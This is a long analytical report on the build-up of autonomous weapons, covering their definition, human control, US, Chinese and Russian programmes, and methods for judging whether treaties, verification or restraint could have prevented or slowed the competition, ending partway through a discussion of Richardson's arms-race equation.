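# Could the arms race in autonomous weapons have been prevented? Treaties, verification and early warning as counterfactuals

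## Autonomous weapons and the competition to build them

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Diplomats have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva since 2013. In November 2026, as A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), they gave themselves two more years to work out an instrument and did not decide whether it will be binding. Meanwhile the United States, China, Russia and some smaller states have kept developing autonomous weapons and have bought rapidly growing numbers of drones of every kind. Many people call this an arms race. Some of them think it was avoidable, and that a ban, a bargain between the rivals, inspections, better handling of incidents, or restraint by a few governments and companies would have slowed it or made it less dangerous.

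That claim is hard to judge without first defining its terms. "Autonomous weapon" covers some equipment that navies have used for decades but excludes most of the drones in the news, and specialists disagree about whether the competition to build these weapons is an "arms race".

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The wording that most governments have worked on comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), where the Geneva talks take place. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December 2025, characterizes such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon and other technology, able to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The experts agreed to this provisionally, on the understanding that nothing was final until everything was. In August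 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, commented on a later draft. It called that draft's characterization workable and urged states not to narrow it (ICRC 2026).

The experts specified that a weapon stays in the category even if an operator sets the target's parameters in advance. This closes a loophole, since somebody always sets the parameters. A system also stays in the category if its users only damage objects or injure people with it, so the word "lethal" does little to narrow the definition. The experts reserved the right to change the wording later or to exclude certain types of system altogether.

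The characterization does not mention artificial intelligence. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (A News, 2026) makes the same point for a general audience, explaining that many military drones are not autonomous weapons and some autonomous weapons do not use AI. Four familiar weapons illustrate the difference between autonomous and non-autonomous weapons.

Landmines are hard to classify. A landmine explodes when something presses on it, so it certainly engages a target without human intervention, but it is doubtful that a pressure plate "identifies" or "selects" anything. A naval mine that compares the sound of a passing ship with stored signatures more plausibly does both. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, defined autonomous weapons more loosely, as weapons that select and engage targets through sensor processing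 rather than human input, and mines fit that definition more easily. The classification matters little in practice because mines already have their own treaty rules.

The close-in gun on a warship fits the GGE's characterization. The American Phalanx, in service since about 1980, has a radar that finds an incoming missile and a computer that classifies the track as a threat and opens fire, all within a few seconds, which is too fast for a sailor to approve each shot. The crew can switch the automatic mode off, but the GGE's wording depends on what a system *can* do, so the gun qualifies either way. Navies have therefore had autonomous weapons for more than four decades, and few people object to this one. The characterization defines a subject for rules, and whether any particular weapon it covers should be illegal is a separate question.

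Loitering munitions are small aircraft with a warhead that circle over an area before diving at a target. The term applies whether the weapon or a human operator picks the target. Israel's Harpy searches for radar emissions and attacks the emitter by itself, so it is an autonomous weapon. The American Switchblade sends video to an operator who chooses the target, so it is not an autonomous weapon, as long as it cannot attack without the operator's choice.

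The war in Ukraine has made drones with final-approach guidance familiar. A pilot flies the drone over a video link, marks a vehicle on the screen and hands over to software that tracks the image and steers the last stretch, usually because jamming is about to cut the link. A person identifies and selects the target, and the software only completes the attack, so on a plain reading the drone is no more an autonomous weapon than a heat-seeking missile that a pilot has locked onto an aircraft. If an engineer changes the software so that a drone that loses its vehicle may look for another one, it becomes an autonomous weapon. An observer could not tell the two versions apart by looking at them, because the airframe, camera and explosive are the same.

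Drone counts do not show how many of the drones are autonomous weapons. The share may be small, and nobody outside the armed forces concerned knows what it is. A News noted that public information often does not establish how far people were involved in an individual attack.

### Human control, and the forum that argues about it

People can control an autonomous weapon, even though it by definition acts without human intervention, by limiting beforehand what it is able to do after launch. A commander who confines an anti-radar drone to one type of radar, a patch of empty sea, two hours of flight and a single attack can predict fairly well what it will do, which he could not if he sent the same drone to search a province for a week.

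The *Rolling text* follows this logic. Under it, states should keep autonomous weapons within a responsible chain of command, limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and restrict the weapons' use to military objects within a defined perimeter. They should also ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning in real time, unless a person intervenes, and that somebody can deactivate it or it neutralizes itself. These measures come under the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegations were still arguing over its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). "Context-appropriate" leaves each military room to decide what its own context requires. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaigning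 coalition, wants stricter rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest.

The GGE operates under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. The CCW's 128 parties, which include the United States, China and Russia, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They decided in 2016 to set up the GGE.

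The CCW grew out of humanitarian law, which aims to spare civilians and soldiers certain kinds of harm. Arms control is the broader practice of limiting the number, type, location or use of weapons by agreement. Between rivals, it usually aims to keep either side from gaining a dangerous advantage or fearing that the other has one. Such agreements tend to depend on verification, which means checking the other parties' compliance through satellite photographs, inspections and exchanges of data. A humanitarian rule can do some good even if one signatory cheats, but a limit between rivals is much more fragile, since the party that keeps it may be worse off than if it had never signed.

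The United States and its allies are competing with China and Russia to build autonomous weapons. China and Russia cooperate, but each has its own forces and its own reasons for building the weapons. Israel, Turkey, Iran and Ukraine also build them, and some of these countries export them, so an agreement among the three largest powers would have left out several producers.

### Two kinds of escalation

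People who worry about escalation with autonomous weapons often mean different things. Some mean an arms build-up, in which the weapons that rivals develop and field grow in number, spread and autonomy. Others mean crisis escalation, in which an incident or a limited fight grows into a larger war. For example, an unmanned patrol boat might misidentify a fishing vessel in a disputed strait and sink it, the other side's drones might return fire, and both governments might learn of this after a dozen exchanges. Such a crisis could happen with small arsenals as well as large ones.

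Reducing the number of autonomous weapons is a different goal from making incidents less likely or less dangerous. A treaty that halved the number of weapons might leave each remaining one just as likely to start a fight, while a hotline between naval commanders might make incidents far less dangerous without reducing the number of drones. Anyone who claims that an earlier choice would have helped has to specify which goal it would have served.

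The arms build-up and the risk of accidental war also rest on different evidence. The build-up can be observed, at least in outline, in official plans, spending requests and deliveries, all of which have grown sharply. No war between great powers has begun through an autonomous weapon. Armies use drones in enormous numbers in Russia's war against Ukraine, and drones have figured in the American war with Iran, but governments chose to start both wars. The case for having prevented accidental war therefore concerns a risk that has not yet materialised, and people can only argue about how likely it was and is.

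### The American programme

The clearest evidence of a build-up is an American budget request. The Pentagon wanted $54.6 billion in fiscal 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), about 240 times the $225.9 million the office received in fiscal 2026, according to *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* in Breaking Defense. DAWG absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era programme to acquire thousands of cheap drones, mainly for the Pacific.

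The figure covers more than autonomous weapons, although it gets quoted as if it were their price. Only $1 billion of it was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion was to come through reconciliation, which lets Congress pass a one-time spending package with a simple majority in the Senate. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Military Times, 2026) broke that sum down: $16.9 billion to procure unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, $4.3 billion for institutions and personnel, and $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", software that lets machines work together. The last item is closest to autonomy proper and makes up about eight per cent of the sum. Some of the procurement money would no doubt buy weapons that meet the GGE's characterization, but the breakdown does not separate them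 from drones that a person flies.

By early December, Congress had enacted none of the $53.6 billion. The House had passed a budget resolution by October with room for $60 billion in defence reconciliation, largely for munitions and the costs of current conflicts, according to *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (MeriTalk, 2026). The administration wanted $350 billion, and the Senate had not acted. In early December, *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* (Defense Daily) described reconciliation as apparently at a dead end. The two chambers had not even agreed on totals for ordinary spending, and they faced a shutdown deadline on 11 December.

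The Senate's appropriators proposed a smaller increase. Their committee's bill for 2027, which was not yet law, contains $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. That $3 billion is roughly a twentieth of what the Pentagon requested, but thirteen times what the office had the year before. The senators did not object to buying drones, but they did object to how the Pentagon wanted to fund them. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they complained that one-time money is poorly suited to lasting programmes because it does not continue under the stopgap bills on which the government often runs. They also complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation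 package almost a year after Congress passed it. Funding through the regular budget would be smaller but much harder to reverse.

On 14 October Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, asked for roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. MeriTalk placed this within the $350 billion reconciliation request, while Military Times treated it as separate from the $53.6 billion and cautioned that the two might not be the same money. Adding the $50 billion to the $53.6 billion could count one request twice.

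The fielding targets are more concrete. Hegseth spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems in the current year and millions in the years after. The Army had announced in December 2025 that $1 billion would pay for about 340,000 small unmanned aircraft over two years, or just under $3,000 each. Tens of thousands were to arrive in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027.

The Pentagon's organisation is changing along with its budget. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), it is to have "service-like authorities", meaning that it could buy equipment as well as direct its use, and the military departments are to create career paths for specialists in robotics. The command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for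 nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new combatant command requires a statute, and Defense Daily, in *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, judged support in the annual defence policy bill to be shaky. The two officials who signed the memo wrote that, without legislation, the secretary could delegate the authorities he already has. A later administration could cut the budget, but it will have a harder time reducing the number of autonomous weapons once officers' careers depend on them.

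### China and Russia

Neither Beijing nor Moscow publishes a budget line comparable to DAWG's, and the available figures measure different things. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used Chinese military purchasing contracts from 2020 to estimate that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. This estimate is much cited but now old. It overstates spending on weapons because it includes software for intelligence analysis and logistics, and it omits secret purchases. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the armed forces showed large unmanned aircraft, undersea vehicles and ground robots. This proves that the hardware exists but reveals little about how many units China has or what they can do without an operator.

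Hindustan Times, in *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027*, reported Donald Trump's claim of 2 December that China's military spending, including subsidies, exceeds $4 trillion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the standard independent source, estimated China's military spending in 2024 at $314 billion and the world's at about $2.7 trillion. Subsidies cannot plausibly explain the difference. The claim still matters because Trump used it to argue that Congress should not cut his defence budget request.

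Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced more than 1.5 million drones of various types in the previous year. The figure is a wartime leader's claim, and most of those drones were cheap models that a person steers to the target. Russia also has the Lancet, a loitering munition whose makers advertise automatic target recognition, but it is unclear how often it attacks without an operator choosing the target. In November 2025 the Russian military made its unmanned forces a separate branch, ten months before Hegseth announced an American counterpart.

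All three powers are investing, and two have reorganised their forces around unmanned systems or begun to do so. Nobody can establish from public sources whether China is spending more or less than the United States on weapons that choose their own targets.

### Whether this is an arms race

In "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory" (2021), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, argued that military AI was not an arms race. Scholars usually reserve that term for rivals whose military spending or arsenals grow abnormally fast because each is reacting to the other. Scharre argued that spending on military AI was small compared with total defence budgets, and that most of what armed forces wanted from AI was general-purpose technology, more like electrification or the computer than the battleship. An air force that uses machine learning to predict engine failures, for example, is modernising. Heather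 Roff similarly objected in "The frame problem" (2019) that AI is a set of techniques and not a weapon in itself, and that officials who keep describing a race may create the hostility they think they are reporting.

Both had a good case when they wrote, and part of it still holds. Even the full $54.6 billion would be under four per cent of the $1.5 trillion that the administration wants for defence, and much of the request would pay for logistics and for shooting drones down. The technology is also less advanced than speeches about it suggest. *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*, in Defense Daily, reported that Kateryna Bondar, who advised the Ukrainian government and now works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thinks drones that operate with little or no human intervention still fall short of their promise.

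But the general-purpose argument is about AI, and it works less well for arms. A one-way attack drone has no civilian use, so a government that plans to go from thousands of them to millions is accumulating weapons, even if its engine-maintenance software doesn't count as one. The rate of growth is no longer ordinary either, at least on the American side, where even the restrained proposal would bring a thirteenfold rise.

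It remains unproven that these countries are building autonomous weapons in response to one another. American officials have given several reasons for their own programs. Hegseth presented the new command mainly as a lesson from Ukraine about adapting quickly, Trump pointed to China, and the Senate's appropriators named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea together. Russia's output has an obvious cause in the war it is fighting, and would probably be high even without the Pentagon's Replicator program. All of this is a build-up, and it may also be an arms race, but showing that would require evidence about motives in Beijing and Moscow that cannot be found in American budget documents.

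Scharre did not think that the absence of an arms race made the situation safe. He worried that militaries under competitive pressure would field systems before testing them properly, and that fighting could become too fast for the people supposed to manage it. Neither danger requires a surge in total spending. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, June 2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, expected to give up some expensive conventional weapons and buy cheap autonomous ones if the extra money never came. The number of autonomous weapons could then keep rising while the defence budget stayed flat, and a test based on spending would detect no race.

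## What it takes to show that an arms race could have been prevented

The claim that somebody could have prevented the build-up of autonomous weapons concerns a history that did not happen. Nobody can observe how many drones there would be if the Geneva talks had produced a ban in 2017. Some historians think such questions are a waste of time. E. H. Carr called them parlour games, and critics who share his view complain that writers can choose a convenient turning point and invent what followed to support the politics they started with. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, took the complaint seriously but thought that historians cannot do without counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. A claim that one thing caused another usually implies that the second would have been less likely without the first.

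### Arguing from a case that never existed

James Fearon's *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) describes two ways to test a claim about what caused an event. A researcher can compare real cases with and without the supposed cause, or imagine the original case without it and argue about what would have followed.

Fearon's main example is the First World War. Stephen Van Evera had blamed the war partly on a "cult of the offensive", the belief among European leaders that whoever struck first would gain an enormous advantage. To support this claim, he imagined the crisis of July 1914 with leaders who understood how strong the defence was. He argued that they would have had less reason to mobilise first, that their armies might have manned their own trenches without crossing any frontier, and that the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have remained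 a minor Balkan affair. He could instead have compared many real international disputes to see whether leaders who held the belief more firmly went to war more often.

This kind of argument relies on facts about the period and on general principles about behaviour, in this case that leaders respond to what they think they could gain or lose. The support is indirect because the principles themselves need evidence from elsewhere.

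The competition in autonomous weapons is a single case, and it is still going on. Earlier arms competitions are useful comparisons, but there are few of them and they differ from this one in many ways. Anyone arguing about whether it was avoidable therefore usually has to imagine what would have happened otherwise, and use the older cases to check the principles behind that reasoning.

### The criteria

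Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin were, according to Levy, the first to turn good practice into systematic rules, in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). They argued that a counterfactual should be clear and logically consistent, change as little of history as possible, agree with established theories and statistics, and rest on generalisations that also hold in new cases. Levy revised and extended the list. Many of the criteria are easiest to see in the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo in June 1914, which set off the crisis that led to the First World War.

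The claim "Without the assassination there would have been no war" is unclear about both the change and the result. The gunman, Gavrilo Princip, might have missed, killed only the archduke's wife, or never had a chance to fire, and Vienna might have reacted differently in each case. "No war" could mean no war between Austria and Serbia or no world war, either that summer or over the next several years. A good counterfactual specifies both the change and the result, but without too much detail, because each added detail makes the imagined history less probable.

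The assassination in Sarajevo is a common example of a counterfactual that changes as little of history as possible. In *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, Lebow (2000) recounts that an accomplice of Princip had already missed the archduke and his wife, and that Princip got his chance because the procession took a wrong turn and the archduke's car stopped in front of him. Had the cars kept to the planned route, the archduke would have survived the visit.

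Lebow contrasts plausible worlds like this one with "miracle" worlds, such as one in which nobody invented nuclear weapons, which would require rewriting a century of science and politics. Miracle worlds can help us judge how much something mattered. John Mueller, for example, imagined the Cold War without nuclear weapons and argued that the superpowers would have stayed at peace anyway, because they remembered the Second World War and were fairly content with what they had. But imagining such a world does not identify a decision that anyone could have made differently. A world without cheap cameras and image-recognition software would contain fewer autonomous weapons, but no government could have chosen it.

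The historian Paul Schroeder objected that a major counterfactual change alters too much to explain anything, and a minor one too little. Levy answered that small events sometimes have very large consequences, as the assassination at Sarajevo did. He is right about assassinations and close elections, but it is less clear that one small event can change the course of an arms race, since many governments, companies and officers push it in the same direction for years.

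The imagined change also has to be compatible with whatever the argument leaves in place, a requirement that philosophers call cotenability. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, and supposed that other technologies, including the car, would have developed in their place. Jon Elster pointed out that a country with the technology for cars could also have built railways. Scott Sagan raised a similar objection to Van Evera's version of 1914, arguing that the great powers had chosen offensive plans partly to protect their allies. If Germany could only have defended its own trenches, it could not credibly have threatened Russia on Austria's behalf, and Russia might then have attacked Austria. Removing the cult of the offensive would therefore have changed the strategic problem too, and perhaps led to a different war.

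A counterfactual claim needs a general principle that connects the change to the result. Chemistry provides one for the claim that a dry match would have lit if someone had struck it. International politics has few laws that reliable. Levy accepts weaker generalisations if researchers can check them against real cases, and most of these concern likelihoods rather than certainties. The political scientist Sekhon illustrated the difference with Theda Skocpol's claim that foreign threats cause social revolutions. The evidence assembled by her critic Barbara Geddes counts against the claim if it means that threats always cause revolutions, but supports it if it means that threats make revolutions more likely. Similarly, one broken treaty does not refute the claim that treaties tend to restrain the states that sign them.

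Predictions also get less reliable as they involve more steps. If each of four steps has a probability of 0.8 given the one before, the probability of all four happening is only 0.41. Pascal suggested that the history of the world would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, and Fearon asked whether the gene for her nose was therefore a cause of the First World War. He thought not, because her nose did not make that war any more likely than countless other outcomes.

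History can also return to its old course after a counterfactual change. A Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 is often cited as a cause of American escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, compared Pleikus to streetcars, since anyone who misses one can catch the next. Leaders can also restore the old course deliberately. In later work, Lebow argued that if the archduke had lived, the growth of Russian power would have forced Germany to give up its offensive war plan by 1917, making war much less likely. Levy replied that German leaders would have foreseen this too and had a strong motive to fight before it happened.

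Levy's reply matters a great deal for arms competitions, in which each side watches the other and adjusts. It also illustrates his last criterion, that a counterfactual must be more plausible than the alternatives. A plausible account of a treaty making things better fails this test if it is more plausible that the signatories would have spent the money on another weapon.

### Helping if adopted, and being open to adoption

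Levy separates two questions that people often conflate: whether a change could have happened, and whether it would have had the predicted effect. A small change in the Florida vote would have made Al Gore president in 2000. It is much harder to say whether Gore would have kept the United States out of Iraq. Frank Harvey studied Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, the failures of American intelligence and the pressure of public opinion, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too.

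Proposals to limit weapons tend to have the opposite weakness. If all the great powers had signed a ban on autonomous weapons and obeyed it, there would almost certainly be fewer of these weapons, but it is hard to imagine the great powers signing.

Fearon argued that objecting that the alternative could not have happened does not refute a claim about causes. Even if European generals were bound to believe in the offensive, their belief may still have helped cause the First World War. But someone who calls an arms race preventable also claims that somebody could have acted differently, and the objection does count against that claim.

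Scholars disagree about how strictly to judge what was possible. Niall Ferguson would consider only alternatives that people demonstrably had in mind at the time. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen are stricter and would consider only options that the relevant actors narrowly rejected. Schroeder would include options that leaders overlooked. Levy's answer depends on why they overlooked them. A counterfactual has to change little of history if a message was lost or an erratic leader ignored an option for no clear reason, but it has to change a great deal, including the leaders' interests or beliefs, if they believed that the option's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

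In the CCW, one party can block a proposal that 127 others support. If that party is Russia, the proposal was "narrowly rejected" only if Russia came close to agreeing, however many others supported it.

These criteria can be regrouped as four tests for an earlier choice. The grouping is this report's own.

1. Was the choice available, given what people then knew and could do?
2. Would the rivals have accepted it?
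3. Would they have kept to it?
4. Would it have reduced the danger?

The first two tests come from the rule of changing little and the debate about what was possible. The third covers the ways history could return to its old course, including cheating, withdrawal and a change of government. The fourth requires a credible link between the choice and its effect, and an honest account of what else would have changed. Clarity and comparison with competing stories matter throughout. A state or company that restrains itself does not need a rival's signature, so the second test is whether its own leaders would have agreed, and the fourth covers how rivals would have reacted.

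### An example with numbers

Suppose that diplomats had a treaty ready, so it passes the first test. Suppose also that there was a 20% chance the rivals would accept it, a 50% chance they would keep to it if they accepted it, and a 60% chance it would reduce the danger if they kept to it. These figures are invented and do not describe any real proposal.

If the rivals adopt the treaty, it has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of working. The chance that they adopt it is 0.2, so before they decide, the chance that it is adopted and works is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. A campaigner who says that the treaty had a 30 per cent chance and a sceptic who says six per cent may agree on every fact, because the campaigner's figure assumes that the rivals adopted it. A six per cent chance may well have been worth pursuing if the attempt took little more than diplomats' time, but it is too low to justify saying that the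 treaty would have prevented the arms race.

Acceptance has the most room to improve in this example. The overall figure would rise from 0.06 to 0.30 if the rivals were certain to accept the treaty, but only to 0.10 if the treaty were certain to work once kept. An advocate who refines the treaty's text but doesn't explain why the rivals would sign is working on the smaller part of the problem.

The calculation leaves out partial results. A treaty that collapsed after six years might still have delayed some weapons, but it might also have let a state that cheated get ahead of one that obeyed it.

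Several earlier choices might have prevented the arms race, but their chances of working are unlikely to be independent, because a government that rejects a ban out of distrust has the same reason to reject inspections and numerical limits. This lowers the probability that at least one would have worked. If there were five choices, each with an independent 0.06 chance, that probability would be 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 0.27. Suppose instead that there is a 0.2 chance that the rivals were willing to accept limits of any kind. If they were willing, each choice had an independent 0.3 chance of working, and if they were unwilling, every choice would have failed. Each choice taken alone still has a 0.06 chance, but the probability that at least one works falls to 0.2 × (1 − 0.7⁵), or about 0.17. Further proposals could not raise it above 0.2, the chance that the rivals were willing.

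One choice can also make another more effective. Inspections would achieve almost nothing without an agreement to inspect. But if workable inspections had raised the chance of acceptance from 0.2 to 0.4 and the chance of compliance from 0.5 to 0.7, the treaty's overall chance of success would have risen from 0.06 to about 0.17.

### Preventing, slowing and making safer

The danger in the fourth test may be the build-up or crisis escalation. A choice can address the build-up by preventing the race or slowing it. Preventing the race means that the rivals never begin to build up rapidly against each other. Slowing it means that the same weapons arrive later, or that fewer of them exist by a given date. Making the race safer means reducing the risk of crisis escalation.

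Prevention is the hardest outcome to show because the effect must be large and last for many years, and every added year gives the rivals another opportunity to resume the race. A claim that some decision delayed a particular weapon by three years is more modest and much easier to defend. The value of that delay depends on how governments would have used it. It would be worth more if engineers tested their systems properly during those years than if each side waited for the treaty to expire.

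Safety measures may have a better chance of acceptance because they require less of the rivals. A hypothetical hotline might have a 0.7 chance of being accepted, a 0.8 chance that both sides then keep it working, and a 0.2 chance that it then stops a crisis that would otherwise have escalated. Its overall chance of success would be about 0.11, nearly twice that of the treaty. The two figures should not be added, because they are the chances of achieving different aims, and those aims can conflict. Sagan argued that in 1914, armies built purely for defence, which sound safer, could have made some wars more likely.

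### Errors in both directions

Hindsight can make a missed chance look more obvious than it was. Hillary Clinton, who had voted in the Senate to authorise the use of force in Iraq, said in 2006 that she would not have done so "if we knew then what we know now". That counterfactual depends on knowledge the senators did not have. A proposal for what governments could have done in 2014 has the same flaw if it depends on them foreseeing the drone war in Ukraine.

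Another common error is to ignore the rivals' motives. "If only Moscow had agreed" explains nothing unless Moscow had some reason to agree. Levy uses game theory to argue that if a government would have done worse by choosing differently, supposing that it did so is a large change to history. But some games have more than one stable outcome. If each side would have been content to hold back as long as the other did, mutual restraint was a realistic alternative, even though both sides actually built up their weapons. Showing this requires evidence of what each side wanted and what it believed about the other.

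People also imagine one large change while holding the rest of history fixed. The competition in autonomous weapons would presumably be milder if Washington and Beijing had stayed on better terms. *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock, 2021) examines whether they could have. But better relations would also have altered trade, alliances and military plans across Asia, so we could not credit the milder competition to any particular decision about weapons. Fearon expected cotenability to be easier to satisfy for specific policy decisions than for causes as broad as nationalism, partly because records often show leaders weighing several options.

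The opposite error is to treat whatever happened as inevitable. Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know how something turned out have trouble recalling that they were once unsure. Lebow noticed the same habit among Cold War scholars, several of whom explained the war's peaceful end as nearly inevitable, using theories that had not predicted it. Arms races are easy to see as inevitable because rivalry and new technology seem to explain them completely. Yet governments have sometimes come close to deciding differently. Some historians argue, for example, that Washington and Moscow came close to banning multiple-warhead missiles around 1970.

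Counterfactuals can correct this bias, but they can also overcorrect. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts how inevitable the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis had been. They gave a second group three points at which events might have gone differently, and a third group the same points with arguments for why each was plausible. The more of this material the experts received, the less inevitable they judged the outcome. Lebow acknowledged that this remedy uses one bias to counter another, because people overrate the likelihood of vivid scenarios, even ones they know to be hypothetical. A long list of missed chances to limit autonomous weapons will therefore make the build-up look more avoidable, even if every item is weak.

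## How the build-up feeds itself

An earlier choice could have slowed the build-up only by weakening one of its causes. Rivals fear each other's weapons, commanders want to decide faster than the enemy, commercial parts keep getting cheaper, and companies and armed services have their own reasons to want more drones. A treaty between rivals mostly addresses the fear, so its value depends on how much of the build-up that fear explains.

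### Fear of a rival's weapons

Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses this problem, the security dilemma, to explain why states that don't want war still arm against each other. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbours, but a navy that can keep trade routes open can also close them to others. Before 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that Germany built its navy against Britain, but he thought the British often forgot that their own fleet could seize German colonies and trade in any dispute.

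The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Attack has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. One test is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. According to Jervis, this ratio mainly affects arms races. Whether it is better to strike first or wait, given both sides' existing forces, mainly affects how dangerous a crisis becomes.

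The spending test explains why some build-ups settle down. Suppose a country buys 100 attack drones and its neighbour can restore its security with 60 more weapons. If the country can offset those 60 at the same ratio, it needs 36 more, the neighbour then needs about 22, and the additions soon become negligible. If each side instead needed 120 weapons to offset every 100, the neighbour would add 120, the country would add 144, and each round would be bigger than the one before.

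For Jervis, a purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. Fortifications come closest. Range also matters to him, and he thought the United States and Israel would have worried more in the early 1970s if the Soviet Union had given Egypt long-range aircraft instead of short-range ones. When states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, they can arm without frightening each other, and an aggressor reveals itself by what it buys. The obvious agreement is then a ban on weapons that are useful for attack.

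States are in the most danger when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 resembled this case, mainly because its leaders misunderstood their own weapons. If they had understood what trenches and machine guns could do, they would have been in the safest of his four worlds, where defence has the advantage and defensive arms look different from offensive ones. He thought that in most periods of history defence has had the advantage, but the two kinds of arms have been hard to tell apart.

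It is unclear where autonomous weapons fit in Jervis's framework. Cheap drones have made it extremely dangerous for troops and vehicles in Ukraine to cross open ground, which favours the defender. But a one-way attack drone that flies hundreds of kilometres to an airfield often costs less than the missile that shoots it down, which favours the attacker. The same airframe can serve either purpose. Jervis also considered weapons that depend on surprise to be almost always offensive, and small drones are easy to hide. A rival can count airframes but cannot see which of them have software that chooses targets, a difficulty Jervis did not have to consider. Autonomous weapons therefore probably belong in one of his two worlds where offence and defence look alike. Better defences against drones could determine which one.

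*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) presents a formal model in which a larger offensive advantage leads to better outcomes for states under some conditions. This is a reason not to treat every technology that helps attackers as a step towards war, but it does little to reassure a government that cannot tell whether its neighbour's drones are meant for attack or defence.

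### Speed, cheap parts and pressure at home

A government that wants people to approve each attack may still drop that requirement because its opponent has. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, warned in 2016 that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines. He said that if those machines decided faster, the United States would have to consider how to compete. This fear concerns how a rival uses its weapons, so limiting their number would not remove it. Delegating decisions to machines also leaves people less time to decide in a crisis.

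People cannot supervise thousands of drones one by one, so a government that buys them in large numbers may also end up with autonomy it had not particularly sought. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) described growing anxiety in Congress about the Pentagon's policy on AI weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgement". Jamming gives armies another reason to want autonomy.

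The consumer electronics and hobby-drone industries made cameras, small motors, batteries and processors cheap, and weapons makers use the same kinds of parts, so the build-up costs less. This is why the US Army can plan to buy small drones for just under $3,000 each. Prices would have fallen regardless of relations between the United States and China. Low prices also let states that could never afford a modern air force join the build-up, and an agreement among the largest powers would not have bound those states.

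Domestic pressure is harder to measure. Jervis noted that cooperation becomes especially difficult when a military-industrial complex makes a state value arms for their own sake. The Pentagon's drone office, DAWG, works closely with private technology firms, according to Defense One. One of them, Shield AI, is to put its piloting software into LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone. Such firms gain from further orders whether or not China builds anything. But domestic interests can also slow the build-up, so counting every lobby as a push towards autonomy would exaggerate the pressure. Officers who fly aircraft or command ships have reasons to protect them from cuts that would pay for drones, and members of Congress complained about the cost and progress of Replicator, DAWG's predecessor.

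### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, tried to describe the growth of armaments mathematically. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his equation for one of two rivals:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is the country's own level of arms, y is its rival's, and dx/dt is the rate at which its own level changes.

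- **ky** is the reaction to the rival's arms. A larger k means that each enemy weapon provokes more building.
- **ax** is "fatigue", the drag from the arms a country already has. Richardson thought that the cost of a large arsenal would discourage further growth.
- **g** is "grievance", a constant push that depends on neither arsenal. Richardson had hostility in mind, but on a looser reading g can also include pressure from industry and the armed services.

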